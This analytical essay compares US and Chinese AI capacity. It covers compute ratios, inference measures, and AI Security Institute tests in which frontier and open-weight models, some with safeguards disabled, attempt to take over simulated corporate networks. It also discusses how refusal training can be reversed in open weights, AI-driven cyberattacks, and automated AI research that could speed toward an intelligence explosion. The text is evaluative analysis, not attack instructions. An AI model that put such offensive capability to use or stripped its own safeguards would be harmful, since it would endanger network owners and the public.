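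The company that makes an adequate model may earn little from it, because customers can run it on their own servers or a hosting company's. Lindy pays a hosting company for computing power, and Coinbase runs the models it uses on its own servers. Moonshot now recovers some of the income by requiring large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to its latest models. Still, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

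An opinion article in Fortune (2026) divides the market into a premium lane for hard work and a commodity lane for cheap open models, with no room in between. A seller in the premium lane has earnings that depend almost entirely on how it ranks against its rivals. A business that buys from the commodity lane benefits no matter who is ahead, and that business may well be in the leader's country. Crossing this threshold therefore helps a follower that wants to use AI more than one that wants to make money selling it.

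### Equal models, unequal numbers

Lennart Heim, who helped develop the formal model of access and performance effects, argues that two countries can have equally capable models without having equal power. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he correctly expected Chinese models to nearly match American ones, and warned that comparing each side's best model leaves out most of the competition.

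Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can make the same product as a rival with ten, but it cannot make as many, try as many new designs or spread its fixed costs as widely. Training one competitive model takes only a small part of a country's chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim said the systems of the time relied on clusters of around 20,000 chips. By then, China had obtained chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s through a single breach of export controls. Two per cent of these would have been enough for a frontier training run, but all of them together would not have matched the chips America had for serving customers.

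A trained model can act as many "virtual employees" at once, and their number depends on the available compute. Heim argues that with ten times the compute, America can employ ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. It can also give each one longer to think about a problem, or serve more people at home and abroad. He expects the advantage to compound because a more productive economy can invest more.

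The tenfold figure is rounded. In the chart in Heim's article, America has 77 per cent of total compute and China has 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. More recently, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to find that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

These shares count chips by location, but Chinese companies can rent chips that stay in America. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by over 60 per cent. On Epoch AI's figures, that would reduce the ratio from about 7 to about 4. But the leader could end these rentals quickly, so a follower cannot depend on them in a crisis.

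China's total stock of chips is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips the country would need for all the AI work it appears to do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other inference would keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. That requires about 431,000 installed chips, to allow for quiet hours and spare capacity. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which puts the total stock at 2.8 million.

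The last step seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already include idle inference chips. Dividing only the number of busy chips by 20 per cent gives at most 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million, since its median figure of 660,000 smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total. But ChinaTalk's separate count of chip supplies came to 2.7 million, so the true number could be at either end of this range.

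Any of these totals supports Heim's argument. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and five American developers together used about 6.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI devoted roughly half of its compute to inference that year, which gave it about twice as much capacity for running models as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China.

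The ratio of American to Chinese compute will probably grow. The compute in newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year worldwide since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and most of it goes to America. Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's plans to close the gap this decade, even if they go well.

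### What ten times the capacity buys

How much a leader gains from running more copies depends on what the copies do. Suppose that both sides have an adequate model, the leader can run ten times as many copies, and output *Y* depends on the number of copies *N*:

*Y* = *A* × *N*^α

Here *A* is a constant that is the same for both sides, and the exponent α measures how strongly output grows with the number of copies. If α is 1, output is proportional to the number of copies and the leader produces 10 times as much as the follower. If α is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies and the leader produces about 3.2 times as much. If the follower already meets all the demand for the task, the leader's extra copies add nothing and both sides produce the same amount.

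Returns are nearly proportional to the number of copies when each copy serves a different customer, as with tutoring or answering support calls. They diminish when the copies work on one problem, because some repeat each other's work or wait for the same laboratory. They also diminish when a company gives AI its most valuable tasks first, leaving less valuable ones for additional copies. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies (an exponent of 0.5), a leader would need a hundred times as many copies as the follower to produce ten times the output.

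Diminishing returns also make each additional chip more useful to the follower than to the leader, so the follower has a stronger reason to rent or smuggle chips. In the square-root case, one more copy adds about 3.2 times as much output for the follower as for the leader.

Efficiency gains let the follower reach the limit of demand without more chips. Suppose the follower can run 100,000 copies today and the leader a million, and that the compute needed to run each copy falls fivefold a year. On the same chips, the follower can run 500,000 copies and the leader 5 million after one year, and 2.5 million and 25 million after two. The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's, assuming output grows in proportion to the number of copies until demand is met.

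| Copies needed to meet each country's demand | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The compute ratio stays at 10 to 1 throughout, but the leader's advantage in output eventually disappears for any task with limited demand. Chatbots for occasional users may already have reached this point. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people who ask a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100s in total.

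Demand for many other uses is growing faster than efficiency. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 and 210 trillion a year later, a 29-fold rise. New customers account for part of the rise, and so do AI agents, which use far more tokens than people asking questions. A follower can expect to meet demand when something outside AI fixes the amount of work, as with tax returns or insurance claims. For open-ended work like software or research, each gain in efficiency may lead people to ask for more, so the tenfold difference remains.

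Extra inference can also let a single copy of an AI achieve more. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes plans that look attractive at first and fail only many steps later, such as a change to military supply lines. A side whose AI can look far enough ahead can spot these traps and set others that its rival will miss. If that foresight depends on longer reasoning, the leader's compute lets it make better decisions as well as more of them. This applies to negotiating a contract against a rival's AI but hardly at all to settling a claim.

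### Measuring national capacity

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and leave the question open. They propose that governments track two simple measures to help answer it.

National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output, such as tokens, at a given quality. Quality matters because, if a task needs a model above a certain capability threshold, only chips that can run such a model count towards the country's capacity for that task. A country could therefore have enormous capacity for simple chatbots and very little for more important work.

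China publishes a similar measure, but it doesn't specify a quality level. The country's daily token use rose from about 100 billion to over 140 trillion in two years, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), and passed 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). These figures measure how much AI people used, which may be less than the country could have supplied.

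China's total of 500 trillion tokens a day is hard to interpret because the number of chips needed to produce it depends on the kind of use. ChinaTalk assumes that an H100 produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour for American business customers. At that rate, the Chinese total would take 26 million H100s, around ten times the highest of the estimates of what China has. ChinaTalk's figures for casual users imply about 12.5 million tokens an hour, which would take only 1.7 million H100s. Small models and short answers probably make up much of the Chinese total. Separate totals for several quality levels would show how much of it could replace skilled work.

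Compute Mobilization Latency is the time a government needs to get computing power ready for a national purpose after deciding to use it. It matters because a country's compute can be split among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent in total but puts two thirds of that into a single national project, which would have at least as much compute as OpenAI.

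Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and can redirect 300 of them after 60 days, while the follower has 100 and can redirect 60 after 10 days. In an emergency that lasts less than about ten weeks, the follower will have applied more total compute, despite having a tenth as much overall. After that, the leader pulls ahead quickly. Mobilisation speed therefore matters for responding to an epidemic or a financial panic, but it adds almost nothing to a decade of economic growth.

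Either quantity would be difficult to measure, because companies keep their use of chips secret and a government could exaggerate its readiness. An exercise in which a government took over some capacity for a day would give better evidence than a declared number, though it would interrupt service for paying customers.

### When chips are not the limit

Heim's argument assumes that the leader can use its extra chips well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, doubts that armed forces can yet do so. He told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no help if "your jaw is wired shut". A hospital or a tax office may have the same problem because of old records, strict rules and staff who distrust the software.

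Many jobs also include steps that AI cannot speed up. Suppose that developing a new drug takes ten years, four for research and six for trials and approval. The follower's AI cuts the research to one year, and the leader's, with ten times the capacity, cuts it to about five weeks. The follower then finishes in 7 years and the leader in 6.1, which is only 13 per cent less time. To save much more time, the leader would have to change how it runs and approves trials, and it would not need more chips to do that.

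China's government is counting more on adopting AI than on having the best models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and that they particularly emphasize robots and other physical products. JPMorganChase likewise describes the US as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on rapid adoption of "good enough" models. Xinhua reports that over 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI, and that quality control by AI visual inspection is more than six times as efficient as human inspection.

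Such figures do not show that China is ahead in adoption, because a factory with one inspection camera counts the same as one that has automated its whole office. ChinaTalk's rough guess is that Chinese companies use about 40 per cent as much AI through business services as American ones do, because they have built it into fewer of their routine processes. If that is right, the United States currently leads in adoption as well as in chips.

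China has more electricity to spare than America. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 per cent of it solar and wind, while American developers complain that they lack power for data centres. OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year. At the same efficiency, one per cent of China's new capacity could in principle power the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, more than China is thought to own. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, and solar panels do not produce at night, but China is still much more likely to run short of chips than of electricity. Its surplus power gives it an advantage only if it can get the chips, or if America's power shortage leaves American chips unused.

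How heavily a country uses its chips would indicate what limits its AI output. Xinhua gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for China's computing facilities, whereas ChinaTalk assumes that only 10 to 30 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any time. Only the second figure counts chips still in transit or awaiting installation. If most installed chips are in use, a larger supply would soon increase output, as Heim argues, but if many are idle, companies first need to find more work for them. DeepSeek doubles its prices at busy times, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer is short of capacity for part of the day.

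Over the next few years, slow adoption will probably limit both countries' use of AI more than chip supply does, especially in hospitals, factories and government offices. This makes the compute ratio less important, but it still matters because software companies and other businesses that already work digitally can use more AI immediately, and other organisations will also run short of chips as they adapt. A follower that relies on slow adoption for protection therefore has to use the time to increase its chip supply.

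### Which economic aims need quantity

Crossing the threshold is enough for a company that wants to cut the cost of a routine task, provided it can buy or rent the capacity to meet its own demand. The same is true of a government that wants to process tax returns, translate documents or give schools a basic tutor. It is also true of a country that wants to keep essential services running if the leader cuts off access to its models, though that country needs the chips within its borders. The amount of work in each case is limited, so the follower can eventually afford it as costs fall.

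The amount of AI a country can run matters more if it wants AI to raise its total output. There is always more software to write or research to do, and a leader with seven times the compute can do more of it, even if diminishing returns and slow adoption reduce the difference to perhaps two- or threefold. If AI adds two percentage points a year to the leader's growth and one to the follower's, the leader's economy will grow by about 10 per cent relative to the follower's in ten years, and that gap will remain when the follower's growth rate later catches up.

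Selling AI abroad also requires the capacity to run a lot of it, because an exporter has to serve foreign customers as well as domestic ones. It earns little if customers can download its model and run it elsewhere. A follower can spread its models widely by allowing downloads, and gain influence over the standards that others use, but most of the revenue will go to whoever owns the chips they run on.

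## Cyber offence

A country needs many chips to raise its total output with AI, but it may need only a few to break into a particular network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the hardest simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built, and its quickest run cost about $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, $1 million would pay for 20,000 runs. An attacker with a short list of targets would gain little from a budget ten times larger. It needs a model that can get in, and better-defended networks require more capable models.

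### How evaluators measure hacking ability

At the lowest level, AI assists a person who does most of the work, for example by explaining how an unfamiliar program behaves. A more capable model can write a working exploit, which is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner hasn't authorised. The most capable models can carry out a whole intrusion, from gaining initial access to taking control of the network, without human guidance.

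Evaluators test individual skills with short exercises, and the AI Security Institute uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require more than ten years in the field. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert ones in 2025. These exercises measure what a model does alone, so they are only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person. A direct test would give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without.

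Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, a public test of models' ability to write exploits. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and records how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

A cyber range tests whole intrusions on a simulated network, where a chain of weaknesses leads from the first machine to full control. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, no security team is watching, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Completing the range is therefore good evidence that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it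 has access, but poor evidence that it could do the same to a bank's network.

### From Mythos Preview to the open-weight models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

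OpenAI soon had this ability too. Its GPT-5.5, also from April, completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts. On a newer set of expert exercises it scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both were well ahead of anything AISI had tested before, and the near tie between them is weak evidence of how dangerous either is. Some sceptics nonetheless took it as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

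The open-weight models that AISI tested next, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were closer to the previous generation. They lagged by 4 to 7 months, less than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the exercises, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier when it was released.

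Open models therefore seem to lag further behind in whole intrusions than in single skills. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If long plans are the problem, improving general-purpose agents would also make them better at hacking, even without training them to hack.

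A lag of a few months matters more when abilities improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that frontier models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a lag of four to seven months means the leader's models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's can.

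The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Kimi K3 and two different lags

AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The first real evidence on that question came from Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together before Moonshot published the weights.

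On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, while the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did much better. The table compares it with earlier models, each of which made ten attempts.

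| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 took over the network at least once in ten attempts, reaching that threshold 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its average progress was about level with that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It had not reached the threshold of producing a complete exploit for a modern browser.

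The 100-day figure is unreliable because each model had only ten attempts. Two equally capable models could easily score one success and three successes, and the real difference could also be larger than the scores suggest. By July, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them completed the range in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts.

A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten is more useful to an attacker with many acceptable targets than to one who needs a particular target. Suppose a criminal tries the model on seven similar, poorly defended companies and does not care which one it gets into. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 52 per cent. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry cannot count on seven attempts, because the first failure may alert the defenders.

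UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' maximum capability. The public uses the American models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The scores are therefore a fairly good measure of the gap between American and Chinese developers, but they overstate the American models' advantage for an outsider choosing a model to misuse.

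### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice environments to reduce its hacking ability, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

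The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, which was already available for download. The figures are Moonshot's own, and no outsider had verified them when the company announced K3.1 Pro.

It is unclear whether the reduction lasts once the weights are published. Developers more often rely on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Moonshot's method may hold up better, because prompting alone cannot make a model use knowledge it never acquired. But a well-equipped user could train the published model further on the missing material, and the model's programming skills would make this easier. If this training takes a few days on rented chips, the filtering will stop only casual users, but if it takes months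 and a specialist team, the filtering will delay most criminals, though probably not a state with its own AI laboratory.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could still publish a model that matches the frontier, which would be enough for a follower to cross a threshold the leader has already passed. The Chinese government may restrict such releases more than Moonshot does. In October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover open-weight models, foreign users could have to wait longer for each new ability while Chinese state agencies get it as early as before.

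### What the autumn attacks show

AI-driven attacks on real organisations increased in the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes a 24 November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

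Most of this evidence points to more attacks and gives no sign of new abilities. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that their tools could do only what a typical attacker could already do. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

If attackers had crossed a capability threshold, investigators would instead find beginners completing intrusions that used to require experts, or attackers regularly breaching well-maintained networks through previously unknown flaws. The NCSC describes neither in its account, and it doesn't specify how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access to closed ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the account how much of the rise came from followers catching up.

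The number of attacks can still rise because the price of an attempt falls below a threshold. Suppose one attempt in a thousand against small businesses brings in $10,000, so the average attempt earns $10. An attacker who pays $85 per attempt loses money. One who pays $1.19, the price of a range run with DeepSeek's model, makes almost $9 per attempt on average, provided the cheaper model succeeds as often. The same kinds of attack would then reach businesses that were not worth attacking before. Falling prices can therefore make models well behind the frontier more harmful.

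The timing is also unclear. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that when the NCSC launched its annual report three weeks before the warning, officials said that AI was uncovering far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be right if some criminals had switched from manual methods to AI agents. Counts of successful break-ins, grouped by how well the victims had maintained their systems, would be more informative than counts of attacks involving AI.

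### Fixed for neglected networks, moving for defended ones

A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing security updates years ago. The capability needed to exploit the scanner's known flaws is a fixed threshold. A model that meets it today will still meet it in five years, however much other models improve, unless the hospital replaces the scanner or disconnects it from the network. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in such outdated technology at scale by 2028.

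A network whose owner keeps it up to date sets a moving threshold, because each fix blocks an attack that used to work. Suppose a software supplier announces a flaw and releases a fix on the same day. The leader's model needs one day to turn the announcement into a working attack, and the follower's needs five. The table shows how long each attack works.

| Owner installs the fix after | Days open to the leader | Days open to the follower |
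|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 | 0 |
| 20 days | 19 | 15 |
| 200 days | 199 | 195 |

The follower has 98 per cent as much time as the leader against the slowest owner, so having the better model hardly matters there. Against the fastest owner, the leader has two days and the follower has none. If both models improve until the follower's also needs only one day, an owner who takes three days is no longer safe from the follower and has to speed up.

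Results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, show how quickly the level of defence needed can rise. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed and found routes that the designers had not intended (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

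The result has limits, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and the NCSC took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside it.

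Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. It averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. The improvement was therefore mainly in skills that are sufficient against an inattentive defender, with little gain in evasion, which matters most against a watchful one.

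How soon a follower can attack successfully depends on the target. In July 2026, Kimi K3 could already take over a small, neglected network some of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy, was out by September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model that can do the same would be available by some time between January and April 2027. That estimate assumes open models match this advance as quickly as they matched earlier ones, and Kimi K3's failure to produce a single complete browser exploit is a reason to expect a longer wait. Nobody can usefully predict when a follower could take over a network with an alert security team, because the team will have changed its defences by then.

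### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI favours defenders. His earlier article *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) suggests why. Hackers have to work unnoticed inside other people's systems, so they can usually make an attack faster, more damaging or easier to control only by giving up some of the other two. On this reasoning, an AI agent that makes an attack much faster will often also make it easier to detect or more likely to go wrong. The autumn attacks fit this pattern, since the NCSC's warning describes the agents' activity as noisy and easy to spot, though it adds that future tools may be stealthier.

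By contrast, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, warns in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that new AI capabilities could shift the balance towards attackers. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term. An attacker can use an unreliable agent today and lose little when it fails, but a company that lets one reconfigure its network may shut itself down. Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to depend on.

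Defenders have one large advantage, which is that a supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers, whereas an attacker has to break into each one separately. AI is already helping suppliers on a large scale. Martin reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system behind most internet servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month, and that large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help defenders, because they let more organisations inspect old, neglected software.

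But fixes protect only the customers who install them. Installing an update promptly closes hundreds of holes with little extra work, while skipping it leaves them all open to attackers, who can study the update to find them. The more flaws AI helps suppliers fix, the wider the gap in security between teams that update promptly and teams that don't. In May 2025, the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind.

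Maschmeyer's argument is therefore more convincing for well-run networks, where an attacker has to stay hidden for a long time, while the CNAS warning is more convincing for neglected ones, where an easily detected attack may finish before anyone looks. Over the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more than defenders, because organisations replace old equipment and change their habits more slowly than open-weight models improve. A follower that wants to disrupt poorly maintained services will benefit even if its models stay half a year behind.

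The balance could change once defensive agents become reliable. According to Futurescot, the NCSC wants "red" agents to search a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents to detect and contain attacks as they happen. An attacker's model would then have to beat a defending model that can respond within seconds. A fixed level of skill would no longer be enough to get in, and the side with the better model, or enough compute to run more copies, would regain much of its advantage.

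## Automating AI research

A model that can do AI research, unlike one that can only break into networks, makes the next model arrive sooner because it can find better training methods. Those methods bring every other ability within reach, so crossing this threshold brings forward the dates of later ones, whether they involve hacking, paid work or something no model can do yet.

The threshold is fixed in the sense that no opponent can raise it by adapting. But research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so AI that can double the pace this year may not be able to keep it doubled next year.

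### From faster research to an explosion

"Automated AI research" can mean several things. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines three other terms.

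| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dramatic acceleration (Anthropic) | Models improve twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |
| Automatability | AI can improve the technology at least as well as human researchers, on its own and at the same cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power |
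| Intelligence explosion | In the mathematical model, ability becomes infinite in a finite time |

A company can meet Anthropic's definition while people still do much of the research. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for considering only full automation.

Full automation also doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could instead slow down if new ideas become harder to find quickly enough. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

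*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1

When algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the amount researchers improve them each year changes directly by *e*₁ per cent, and the AI's ability rises by *e*₃ per cent. When the AI becomes 1 per cent more able, yearly improvement changes by *e*₂ per cent. The total effect is *e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃. If *e*₁ is 0.5, *e*₂ is 0.8 and *e*₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *e*₂ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

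Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to be self-sustaining, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent, enough to double it every five points. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by around 9 per cent, which doubles it every eight points. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising.

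### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence about a leader comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks working at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

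Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

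Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed a separate early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

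If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with algorithms and training compute each contributing a factor of about 3.2. To grow a hundredfold a year with no change in the growth of training compute, algorithms must contribute a factor of about 32, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra assumes that research effort depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so that

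effort = √(labour × compute)

Tripling the effort with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the current figure at roughly ten times because ideas also get harder to find, though she considers this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

Code output is a weaker guide. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. A commenter replied that a team can code and test more ideas without having better ones.

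AI may also not be the reason for the faster pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount in late 2025. This could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

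Epoch AI found some support for the view that training methods drove the earlier acceleration. In the one measure that showed no acceleration, models had only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the current pace. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused it.

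Forecasts of full automation differ by years. A simple METR model from February 2026 predicted that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data that puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so forecasts from early in the year may already underestimate the pace.

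### OpenAI's falling loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, expressed as log-perplexity and measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

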